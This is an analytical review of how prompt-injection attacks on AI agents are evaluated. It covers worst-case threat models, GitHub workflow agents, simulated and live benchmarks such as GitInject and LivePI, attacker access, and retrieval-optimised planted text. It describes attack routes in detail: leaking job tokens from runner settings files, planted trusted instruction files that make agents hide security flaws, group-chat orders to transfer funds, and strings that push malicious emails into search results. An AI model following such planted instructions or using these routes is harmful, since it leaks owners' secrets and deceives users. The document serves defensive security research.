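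Some defences that restrict what the agent may do, instead of trying to recognise malicious text, did much better in tests by Ma and colleagues. Progent and DRIFT limit the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE checks where the values in a sensitive call came from. All three kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of user request in the main tests. CaMeL, which also tracks the flow of information, gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested restricted the agent in this way, so their result is not evidence that every kind of defence fails.

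### A white-box attack on Gmail

White-box access is often the least plausible assumption in an attack paper. Raff and colleagues thought that anyone with it had probably already broken into the company. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a 2025 case where the attacker needed only a public download.

Gmail checks attachments in stages. After a quick scan for known malware, a neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type so that Gmail can send it to a suitable scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it. Google had released Magika as open-source software. The researchers suspected that Gmail used the same model with the same parameters, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results.

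They used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change, avoiding any that affected how the file worked. Changing 13 bytes evaded Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types. They then worked with Google's engineers on a fix that scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. They tested this defence against an attacker who knew the method and trained 512 substitute models on similar data, but did not have the key. Changing 50 bytes then worked only 20% of the time. Google has deployed the fix in Gmail.

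The figure from before the fix is for an attacker who had the exact model that Gmail used, while the figure from after it is for an attacker who had neither the new model's parameters nor the key. The comparison is fair under Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and Google can replace the key. But according to the study, an attacker who obtained full access could still succeed. Keeping a retrained model private would have helped less, since attacks developed on one substitute model and limited to 10 bytes worked 35% of the time, and attackers could improve on that by training more substitutes.

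These percentages measure how often the attack fooled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. To demonstrate the attack on the whole system, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect. They removed its file extension because Gmail also uses extensions to route files. The PDF reached another of their accounts and opened on a Linux computer, but some recipients might not have been able to open it. The study shows that white-box access can be easy to get, but it reports no criminal use of the attack.

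That lesson applies to agents only when the attacker has the parameters of the agent's model or a closely related one, as with products that run open-weight models. Hofer and colleagues took attacks developed with the parameters of Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The attacks worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attack skill is also becoming easier to obtain. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without a chance to test it first, did about as well as human contestants. The strongest attackers are still less accessible. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, the Gemini 4 Argon attacker ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen its use. Attackers running on three open-weight models succeeded in no more than about 3% of tasks against the same target.

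### Claims about defences and claims about danger

Much of the dispute comes from expecting the same evidence for two different kinds of claim. Saying that a defence works means that no attacker of a given kind gets past it more often than the defender can tolerate. A single counterexample refutes that claim, so the test should use the strongest plausible attacker. The claim that users are in danger is about whether somebody has the means and the motive to harm them. Evidence for it should come from an attacker with ordinary means, facing a system with its usual protections.

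Giving the attacker more power in a test makes a defence's survival stronger evidence that the defence works, but makes a successful attack weaker evidence of danger in practice. The same result can therefore support one claim strongly and another only weakly.

| Test result | "This defence works" | "Users are in danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker succeeds | Refuted for attackers this strong | Unsettled, since ordinary attackers may not be able to do it |
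| Strong attacker fails | Supported, if the search was thorough | Less likely by this route |
| Ordinary attacker succeeds | Refuted | Supported |
| Ordinary attacker fails | Barely supported | Less likely for now, by this route |

Ji and colleagues evaluate defences against fixed templates written by an attacker with no knowledge of the system. They call this reasonable because real attackers usually have little computing power or inside knowledge. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger today but a poor way to judge a defence, as their own later experiments support. When they designed attacks around the weaknesses of particular defences, success rates rose as much as fourfold in one case and nearly fivefold in another.

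In Kurakin and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 99 of 100 tasks, so the model can't be relied on to resist planted instructions on its own. This doesn't show that attackers could hijack nearly every agent that uses the model, because the unwanted actions were mostly harmless and the researchers had switched off the protections outside the model. In a separate test with those protections on, which is closer to what a user would face, a different attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios. That test also used harmful goals and allowed only 25 queries, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the protections.

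A defence doesn't always have to stop the strongest attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a company that claims only this protection can reasonably test its filter on such attacks. The company has to state that limit, because a buyer may otherwise assume that a low attack success rate applies to all attackers.

### What "worst case" can leave out

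Critics can object that "worst case" excuses any assumption. If researchers never have to show that their attacker could exist, they can grant it whatever makes the attack work. Gruss, a security researcher at Graz University of Technology, raises a different objection in *Every Threat Model is Wrong*. He argues that, contrary to a common belief, a model that is more pessimistic than reality is safe to rely on only when there is no adversary, because an adversary can attack in a way the model doesn't cover.

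One of his examples is SGX, an Intel technology that isolates part of a program so that even the computer's operating system cannot read it. Treating the operating system as an enemy is very pessimistic, but Gruss and his co-workers could still recover the bits of a secret key by observing how a program used the processor's cache. In a newer technology that protects whole virtual machines, the attacker could work out a six-digit login code one digit at a time, in at most 60 guesses instead of a million. Gruss complains that manufacturers dismiss such attacks as outside their threat model, even though the attacks work.

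This is a good reason not to assume that a pessimistic model is complete, but it isn't a reason to prefer a more optimistic one. Gruss recommends separating the threats a designer aims to stop from those nobody yet knows how to handle, and doing more research on whatever the threat model leaves out. For example, the developer of an email assistant could test it against hostile messages as severely as possible and still list contaminated memory as an unsolved problem.

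A permissive threat model can answer the complaint that "worst case" excuses anything by limiting what the attacker can reach. Generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and effort are easier to defend, because knowledge leaks and computing power can be bought. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, but they distinguish a few days of work on commodity hardware from the impossible amount needed to break a good cipher. Wallace and colleagues strictly limit what the attacker can reach. They reject attacks that change how the agent's search tool works. They also don't let the attacker edit the file in which a user gives a coding agent its standing instructions, and someone who could edit that file would have little reason to plant instructions in a web page.

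Preparing for the worst case can also make agents less useful. Ma and colleagues found that the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. A company deciding whether to accept that loss needs to know how often ordinary attackers would succeed without the filter, which a worst-case test can't measure.

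## The view that only tests of complete systems answer the question

For a simulation to show how often attacks on an email assistant would succeed, its designers must guess correctly how the real mail server, the permissions and the software around the model behave. Supporters of the third view think designers often guess wrong. A simulated attack may succeed because the simulation lacks a barrier that the real system has, or fail because the simulation lacks something the attacker could have used. Supporters therefore want end-to-end tests, which run the complete system from the attacker's first action to the final harm.

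Much of their evidence concerns agents that help maintain software on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Outsiders can easily send text to these agents, the agents' settings are often public, and researchers can cheaply build a working copy of the whole system.

### Agents in GitHub workflows

GitHub stores code in repositories. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, which reports a bug or asks for a feature, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. The repository's owner can add a workflow, a file of steps that GitHub carries out on a temporary computer, called a runner, whenever such an event occurs. Many workflows now call an AI agent to label new issues or review proposed changes. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent for GitHub, and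 a few thousand that refer to OpenAI's or Google's.

An outsider who wants to attack such an agent must first get the workflow to start. Daelman notes in *PromptPwnd*, a report for the security company Aikido, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents run by default only for people with permission to change the repository. Owners can switch that check off. GitHub can also hold an outsider's workflow until a maintainer approves it. Many other AI components have no such check. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that only 21 of the 1,033 ready-made components they examined let the owner control who could call them. Of the 881 workflows they found in which outside text could flow to a model and on to something sensitive, 362 had an effective check on who could start them.

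The attacker's text must then reach the model. Some workflows paste the title and body of an issue into the model's input. Others pass on only the issue's number and let the agent fetch the text with a tool. Wang and colleagues recommend this second method, but Daelman reports that it did not stop his attacks on Claude once outsiders could start the workflow.

The harm depends largely on the agent's credentials. GitHub gives each job a token, a temporary password that lets the job act on the site. The default token expires when the job ends and covers only the workflow's own repository, so an attacker who gets it must use it quickly and can do only what the owner allowed the job to do there. If the repository is public, anyone can already read the code, so the main danger is that the attacker changes something. But some owners give the agent a longer-lived token that covers every repository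 in their organisation, including private ones. The same model, following the instructions in the same hostile issue, could then publish a company's private code.

The runner may also hold keys for other services, such as the account billed for the model. Limiting the GitHub token doesn't protect those keys.

### Simulators compared with live runs

Simulated benchmarks replace an agent's tools with imitations that intercept each call and return a prepared or generated answer. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated applications, and it scores both the attacks and the user's tasks. InjecAgent measures how often agents comply with an attacker's goal. In its original tests, agents running GPT-4 did so 24% of the time. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates the tools. WASP tests agents that browse the web, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple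 attacks written by people still work on leading models. These benchmarks make it easy to give many models the same test, but their designers must decide beforehand what each tool can return.

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a program that tests attacks on real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, submits the attacker's text and lets GitHub run the workflow as usual. It then inspects the repository to see what happened, and deletes it. The researchers compared the live results with those of three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and user task. In the live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 combinations and failed in the other 55.

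| Simulator | Working attacks it detected (of 14) | Failed attacks it counted as successes (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The last column is misleading because predicting that every attack would fail would be right in 55 of 69 cases (79.7%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu did exactly that. AgentDojo predicted that 12 attacks would succeed, but only four did.

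The simulators missed attacks because they lacked files that exist on a real runner. A standard GitHub step that copies the repository to the runner also leaves the job's token in a settings file. On a real runner, an agent that obeyed the attacker could find the token there and post it in a public comment. In the simulators, the same command returned nothing, so the attack counted as a failure. The simulators also raised false alarms because they lacked GitHub's barriers, such as a sandbox that hides some secrets from the agent's commands and a block on outgoing traffic. The researchers found the route through the settings file only after three simpler attempts had failed against such barriers.

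This comparison shows that both kinds of error occur, but not how common they are. The 69 combinations came from only ten attack tasks. The researchers chose six because they depended on features of a real runner, two because real barriers would stop them, and two as controls on which simulation and reality should agree. A different mix would have given different error rates. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the three benchmarks were not designed for GitHub, and that a simulator with a more complete copy of the runner would do better. Testers could also avoid some of the misses by recording the commands an agent proposed separately from their output, because the models had often obeyed the attacker and the simulators had only failed to return what the attacker wanted.

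Running the real software doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that the researchers attack an agent that repairs failing tests. Text planted in an error log would get the agent to attach an official version number to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it on the same software from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves blank for outsiders.

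### Trusted files and limited permissions

The most serious attacks that Isbarov and colleagues found depended on the harness passing a file from the repository to the model as trusted instructions. Coding agents look for this file, in which the owner explains the project's conventions. If a workflow copies an outsider's pull request to the runner before starting the agent, the outsider can supply the file.

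The researchers tried similar attacks by both routes on nine models. When the instructions were in the text of a pull request or issue, six of the models refused every attempt to steal information or corrupt a review. When the instructions were in the trusted file, seven of the nine obeyed both of the attacks tested, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. A test of whether a model ignores instructions in a stranger's message would have been a poor guide to these systems, because the harness presented the stranger's text as the owner's. The researchers ran each attack only five times, so a model that never obeyed in those runs might still obey up to about 43% of the time.

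One of the attacks didn't steal anything. The planted file told the agent, which was reviewing a pull request, to leave a certain kind of security flaw to another team. Without the file, Claude had flagged the flaw. With it, Claude's review treated the flawed code as acceptable. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, since the harm comes from a warning that the agent fails to give. The researchers tested several changes to the workflows against nine attacks and five ordinary tasks:

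| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge code | 9 | 4 |
| Don't leave the token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove instruction files of the tested type | 3 | 4 |
| The previous three together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |

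Keeping the token off the runner takes one line in the workflow file and had no drawback in these tests. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack, but only by refusing service to outsiders, whose contributions some projects depend on. One attack that worked despite all the other changes made the agent process and write as much text as possible, costing the owner about $1.11 per pull request.

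GitInject also relies on permissive assumptions. It tests only workflows that start for outsiders without a maintainer's approval, and a maintainer who withholds approval stops all the attacks. For Google's agent, GitInject replaced the usual trigger with one that gives outsiders' pull requests access to the repository's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning, and the theft of the key for Google's model depended on it. A live test can therefore favor the attacker too, so readers have to check its settings as they would a simulation's.

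### Three disputed reports

Some researchers who favour live tests also argue that most published attacks on GitHub agents would fail in practice. An attacker has to start the workflow, get text into the model's input, fool the model and then find a useful credential, and a report can easily assume that one of these steps will succeed. Three reports have drawn this criticism.

The complaint that PromptPwnd names four products but demonstrates an attack on only one is correct. Daelman describes a full attack in which Google's Gemini CLI, used to sort incoming issues, published secret tokens in the text of an issue. He tested this on a private copy of Google's repository with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days of his report. For the other three products, he explains which settings would make a workflow vulnerable. A workflow using OpenAI's agent is vulnerable only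 if two unsafe settings are on at once. He reports that Anthropic's agent, with its check on outsiders switched off, would "almost always" leak a privileged token, but he doesn't give the number of trials or name the models.

In Daelman's defence, he identifies the non-default settings, and he held back details of other affected workflows until their owners could fix them. But without those details, his claim that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected is hard to evaluate. Aikido also sells a product that scans for the problem.

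Later tests of Anthropic's agent, when set to allow outsiders, gave mixed results. Isbarov and colleagues posted an issue asking it to reveal the repository's token, and three Claude models refused in all 15 runs. Microsoft (2026) succeeded with a different attack. It found that the harness hid the runner's secrets from the agent's shell commands but not from its tool for reading files. Microsoft's planted text got Claude to read the key for the model's own account and print it in a form that GitHub's scanner for leaked keys didn't recognise. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it by 5 May. These results don't support "almost always", but they show that the setting was dangerous and that one failed attack proves little about a system's security.

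Microsoft began this work after seeing people try to attack agents in public repositories. In one case, a hostile issue in a copy of a well-known documentation project got the agent to propose a page containing hidden malicious code. Microsoft believes the person responsible was using the copy to test which attacks worked. The code could have harmed the site's visitors only if a maintainer or another automated process had accepted the change.

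The second disputed report concerns GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma published in July 2026. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes an agent that read an issue's text and posted a public reply when somebody assigned the issue. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma's researchers wrote an issue that posed as a request from a vice-president of sales and asked for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent posted them publicly. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got past them.

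Critics object that the agent could leak private data only because it had a credential covering the whole organisation. With the default token, it could not have read the private repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also blames the configuration. Noma hardly disputes this. It advises owners to give agents only the permissions they need, and it proposed that GitHub warn users about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported that GitHub had not added the warning, while Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation but issued no security advisory.

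The objection shows that GitLost doesn't threaten every user of GitHub's agents, but not that the attack is unrealistic. Some teams have good reasons to let an agent read several repositories, for example when a bug in one comes from code in another. It is unknown how many teams combine that access with public replies to strangers. The workflow started when somebody assigned the issue, which on GitHub is normally up to the maintainers or their automation, so the claim that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait is incomplete.

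The third report, by Wang, Hou and colleagues, covers far more workflows than the other two. They wrote a program that reads workflow files without running them. It traces text that outsiders can write, such as the body of an issue, into a model's input, and then traces the model's output into later commands. The program flagged 519 of 13,392 workflows, and after manual review the researchers judged 496 of those exploitable.

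The resulting precision of 95.6% measures how often human reviewers agreed with the program about what an attacker could do, not how often attacks would work. Once hostile text reaches a model, the program treats all of the model's output as influenced by the attacker, without checking whether the model would follow the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the paths may be hard to exploit in practice because of a repository's policies, missing secrets or workflows that no longer run.

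The harm also varies a great deal among the 496 cases, which a single count of vulnerabilities doesn't show. In the study's main example, from OpenAI's repository for Codex, a model chooses labels for new issues and a script applies them. An attacker who controlled only the model's answer could mislabel an issue, which is a nuisance. In other workflows, the model or a later script can run commands or change files.

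Wang and colleagues can reasonably reply that maintainers took their warnings seriously. They formally reported 85 cases and received 26 responses, and in 24 of these the maintainers accepted or fixed the problem. At least two cases received entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. A maintainer may fix a workflow without checking that an attack works, so this doesn't prove that all 24 were exploitable, but it is strong evidence that the program finds weaknesses that owners didn't intend to leave open. The study is also the only one of these that looked at thousands of workflows that people had set up for their own use.

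The critics are therefore right that these reports leave out important steps, but they haven't shown that most of the attacks would fail. Showing this would require live tests on a fair sample of the reported workflows.

### Tasks that depend on outside text

Simulated benchmarks can also mislead through their choice of tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. An agent can do such a task while ignoring every instruction in the outside text it reads. In many real tasks, though, the agent can't know what to do until it has read that text. For example, an office worker may ask her agent to work through a checklist that a colleague wrote, or to book a room only if the latest email confirms the meeting.

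This matters most for tests of defences. A defence that cuts the agent off from all outside instructions will block most attacks, and it will appear to have no drawbacks if none of the ordinary tasks in the test need those instructions. The review's benchmark, AgentPI, adds five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it reads, along with attacks suited to them. None of the eight defences tested combined strong protection with good performance on ordinary tasks and a short delay. Some of those that control the agent's actions used up to three times as much time or computation as an undefended agent, while others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

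The finding qualifies the good results that Ma and colleagues reported for defences that allow only tool calls that fit the user's request. If the request is "do what the checklist tells you", there is little to check a tool call against.

But the finding only partly supports the view that researchers need to test complete systems. Overly simple tasks would distort a live test in the same way, and AgentPI shows that a benchmark can include harder tasks.

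### A live assistant with test accounts

Zhao and colleagues ran LivePI, the broadest of these live tests. They installed OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can message through chat apps, on a rented virtual machine. They gave it working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a browser, a folder of invented personal files and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacks had five goals, including sending private files to an outsider, turning off the machine's firewall and transferring money. The researchers ran 169 cases on each of five models. A language model judged the results, with checks for real effects such as sent emails and wallet transactions.

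The overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it varied much more between channels than between models. The last row of this table can be derived from the others.

| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
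| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chat (154) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

The overall rates depend heavily on how many cases each channel has. Weighting all five channels equally would give rates from about 30% to 52%. Nobody knows how often real attackers would use each channel, so neither set of figures estimates the risk to a typical user.

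The group-chat attacks were the simplest in the study. The attacker belonged to the same group as the agent, addressed it by name and asked for what they wanted. OpenClaw's default setting lets any group member do this. The researchers found in OpenClaw's code that it passes group messages to the model with the same label as the owner's messages, but labels tool results differently. The model could therefore fail to distinguish a stranger's request to transfer money from the owner's. Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 used group chat.

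The failure in these attacks is better described as one of access control, because OpenClaw didn't reliably separate what the owner may order from what others may. It isn't obvious that the attacks are indirect prompt injections, since the attacker gave the agent an order directly, with no disguise and no help from the user. Zhao and colleagues count group messages as untrusted outside content, which makes sense from the owner's point of view, but a group message can also be a legitimate instruction. A team that adds an agent to its Slack channel probably wants all its members to be able to ask for a summary, but not to empty the owner's wallet.

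However one classifies it, the result is good evidence for testing the whole system. The weakness was in the harness, and a test that gave the models the same words as a tool result would have missed it. But now that the cause is known, a simulation could reproduce the weakness by copying the label. The live test was most valuable for finding a weakness that a simulation's designers might not have thought to include.

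The local-document attacks also raise a question about permission. The user asked the agent to open a to-do list and complete its items in order, and the attacker had added an item. An agent that carried out the extra item was, in a sense, doing as it was told. It still failed, because no sensible owner would expect a to-do list to have the agent post their wallet's keys to a stranger. But telling the agent to ignore every instruction in the list would make the request pointless. AgentPI was designed with such tasks in mind, where the agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads and reject others.

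In the four repository cases, the user's coding task led the agent to install or load a software package containing code that did the harm as soon as it loaded, so the attacker didn't need to persuade the model in words. All four attacks worked on four of the models, and two worked on Claude Opus 4.6. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating these as precise rates, since an attack that works half the time would succeed four times in a row in about 6% of such tests. A human programmer who installed the same package would also have been a victim, so this is as much an ordinary software attack as an attack on AI. A simulation can't detect it if the imitation tools never run the code.

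The researchers then added a filter on incoming text and a set of rules that could block tool calls or hold them for the owner's approval. With both in place, none of the 169 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the sensitive resources in this set-up, and they reran the same attacks without adapting them. The tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that defences that stop a fixed list of attacks often fail against new ones. Running the attacks on a live system doesn't solve that problem, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that their defence offers general protection.

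### The case against relying on live tests

The results of live tests can go out of date within days. Google took four days to fix the flaw that Daelman found, and Anthropic took six to fix the one that Microsoft found. Isbarov and colleagues told the affected companies about their attacks before publishing, so any of their results may have changed since. They reply that this is the purpose of reporting flaws, and that the underlying weakness will outlast any single attack because owners need some way to tell an agent about their project, and an agent that ignored their instructions would be of little use. This answer is good for trusted files but weaker for an isolated bug such as the unprotected file-reading tool.

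Simulated benchmarks also become outdated. Zhao and colleagues note that the public attacks in the widely used Agent Red Teaming benchmark don't work on leading models.

Live results are also hard to compare. A later run may use a different version of the model, the harness or GitHub itself, and the researchers control none of them. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of their attacks on GitLab, another site for sharing code, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Stealing a token through the text of a pull request failed in every run on GitHub and GitLab but worked in every run on Hugging Face. This supports the claim that details of the system matter, but it also means that a result from one platform may be weak evidence about another. A simulator that gives every model the same test is better for comparing the obedience of 20 models.

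Live tests are slow, which limits how many attacks they can try. One GitInject run typically takes one to two minutes. The strongest attacker in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 tasks. At GitInject's speed, 32,000 attempts would take between 22 and 44 days if run one after another. To save time, Isbarov and colleagues do most of their search with a simplified test. They rebuild the model's input on their own computer, where an attempt takes less than five seconds, and confirm a promising attack with a live run. This method can discard attacks that would work only on the real system.

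The law and research ethics also limit live tests. Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they owned, and paid for the computing themselves. They didn't test an attack they had thought of that might get a victim's account with a model provider suspended, because it would have meant sending material that is illegal in most countries. Zhao and colleagues likewise used their own accounts and money. Responsible researchers therefore run live tests on systems they configured themselves, and the results apply to other people's systems only if those have similar settings.

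Surveys of real configurations can supply that missing information. The scan by Wang, Hou and colleagues covered thousands of workflows but didn't test whether the agents would follow an attacker's instructions, and GitInject tested this in only a few workflows. Researchers could copy a random sample of the 496 workflows into test repositories, keep the original permissions, substitute dummy secrets, and attack them from an outsider's account. The share of workflows compromised would give a much better estimate of how many reported vulnerabilities are real than either side has now.

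## Attacker access: placing the text, getting it read and knowing the target

Testing from an outsider's account shows what an attacker on GitHub can reach. For most other agents, authors have to justify the access they assume by answering three questions: whether the attacker can write to something the agent might read, whether the agent will read it, and what the attacker knows about the agent and its user. An attacker may have one kind of access but lack another. For example, anybody can publish a web page, but few people can get a stranger's agent to open it.

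### Who can write to each channel

This table ranks the main channels by how much privilege an attacker needs to write to them, from least to most.

| Channel | What the attacker needs | What a paper should show |
|---|---|---|
| Public web page | A website, or one that accepts comments | The agent finds and opens the page during an ordinary task |
| Email or calendar invitation | The user's address | The agent handles messages from strangers, after any spam filter |
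| Shared document | Permission to edit, or a user who accepts outside files | Who can edit the document, and why the attacker is one of them |
| Code repository | An account to open an issue, or a maintainer's approval to change files | Which of these the attack uses, and whether an outsider can start the agent |
| Tool or plug-in | A victim who installs it | Why people would install it, and what the planted text adds to the tool's code |
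| Agent's memory | An earlier session that stores the text, or access to the stored data | How the text gets into memory and comes back later |
| System prompt | The developer's own access | How an outsider gets it, and why they would still need the attack |

The order is rough, because the privilege a channel requires can vary between systems. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of a system that trusts email from inside the organisation but not from outside. An attacker who takes over a colleague's account avoids the restrictions on outside mail, but needs much more access than a stranger with an email address. An author who writes only that the attacker sends an email hasn't specified which of these levels of access the attack requires.

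*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line terminal, assumes that the attacker plants text ahead of time, for example in the README file that introduces a public project. Attackers can do this in a project they own, but they must then give the victim a reason to download it. A popular project already has users, but its maintainers must accept the change.

A tool gives the attacker a channel only if the victim installs it. Such an attack is easily confused with one that uses tools the victim already has. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the security company LayerX found that a calendar event could get Claude to run commands on a user's computer. The user had installed an extension that could run commands, and had asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Anthropic declined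 to fix this because it "falls outside our current threat model", explaining that the victim must have chosen to install the tools and let them run without asking permission.

Anthropic's reply concerns the victim's set-up. The attacker only had to get an event onto the calendar, not supply the extension. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that other researchers hijacked Google's Gemini through calendar invitations in January 2026, so this kind of access is ordinary. Anthropic's point is relevant to how many people are at risk, because LayerX's figure of more than 10,000 counts active users of the extensions, many of whom may never give Claude such a vague instruction. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts reports of third-party text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent under its *Safety Bug Bounty*.

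### Access that makes an attack redundant

Someone with the access at the bottom of the table may not need an attack at all. Raymond Chen (2026), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, describes a report to Microsoft that an attacker could get past Windows security policies by changing certain settings. But only an administrator can change those settings, which exist to let administrators set the policy. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because someone inside can open the door.

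The same reasoning can show whether an attack in a paper is redundant. It is redundant if the assumed access alone would let the attacker achieve the same goal with no more effort, expense or risk.

Someone who can rewrite an email assistant's system prompt can directly tell it to forward the profit forecast. Someone who has logged in to the office worker's mailbox to plant a message can read the forecast there. A stranger who emails her passes the test, because being able to send her mail doesn't let them read her mailbox. A colleague who already has the forecast gains nothing by stealing it through her assistant, but might gain a lot by getting the assistant to approve a payment in her name.

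Attacks through tool descriptions are harder to assess. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker writes the text that tells the model what a third-party tool does, while the tool's code stays harmless. Whoever supplies a tool could usually put the malicious behaviour in the code, which can do harm without manipulating the model. If the code runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions, a hostile description adds little. But code that runs on the supplier's own server can't open the user's files, whereas the description might get the agent to fetch them with another tool. The attack also makes sense if a tool registry checks code more carefully than descriptions. The paper assumes harmless code to focus on attacks on the model, which is a reasonable scope but isn't evidence that such attackers exist.

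The test can also wrongly dismiss as redundant an attack that makes the attacker's access last longer, reach further or leave fewer traces. For example, someone with five minutes at an unlocked laptop could read the owner's mail, but could also plant a memory that makes the assistant keep forwarding it after the owner returns and changes the password.

### Getting the agent to read the text

An agent usually can't fit a whole mailbox into the model's input, so it searches for relevant messages first. In one common method, an embedding model turns the question and each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then retrieves the few messages whose lists are closest to the question's.

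Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that earlier tests mostly skipped the retrieval step. In some, the attack was in the latest email and the user asked about that email. Others used a collection that held a single malicious text, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words. These tests show how a model responds to planted text, but not how often the text would reach it.

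The researchers tested retrieval on 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions, planted one malicious document per question, and checked whether the system retrieved it among its top five results. Malicious documents that had not been tailored never appeared in the top five.

The method puts a short string in front of the planted text to bring it closer to the question. A program finds the string by trial and error. With 5 to 10 tokens (words or parts of words), the system retrieved the planted text nearly every time on seven of the collections. Two harder collections took about 15 tokens to reach rates typically above 80%. Repeating the user's question in the planted text was less effective, and on one collection it worked only about 20% of the time.

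The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but competition from genuine documents did. The planted text reaches the top five only if it is closer to the question than the fifth-closest genuine document. In the largest collection, that document's similarity to the question averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed, where 1 is a perfect match. A question that many genuine emails already answer should therefore be harder to target.

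The attacker needs to add one document, send queries to the embedding model, and know the user's question. They don't need to see the other documents or any model's parameters. Searching for a string that works cost as little as $0.21 per question with commercial embedding models. An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model the system uses can make the string with a different one. Strings made with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested, but strings made with a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's only 10% of the time.

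The most generous of these assumptions is that the attacker knows the question, though the attacker may not need the exact words. Rewording the questions cut the retrieval rate by less than 10 percentage points on most collections. An attacker with only a rough idea of the user's interests could prepare texts for 100 likely questions for $21 at the lowest price. However, 100 strange emails would be easier to notice than one.

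Chang and colleagues then attacked agents that searched a real mailbox from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Claude wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, and the researchers planted one email for each. In the most serious attack, the email was meant to make the agent run code that would steal login keys for other computers. The table gives the success rates for a single agent and for a team of agents that divide the work.

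| Planted text | GPT-4o, single | GPT-4o, team | GPT-4o-mini, single | GPT-4o-mini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted directly, no search | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| With the question repeated | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| With the generated string | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| With both | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

The study's headline figure of 80% therefore applies to one model in one setup. In these code-stealing tests, the search found the planted email every time, even when the email only repeated the question. The generated string clearly improved retrieval only for a self-spreading phishing message, which reached the top five results about 60% of the time when it repeated the question instead. An attacker who targets one person's mailbox and can guess the question may not need a generated string.

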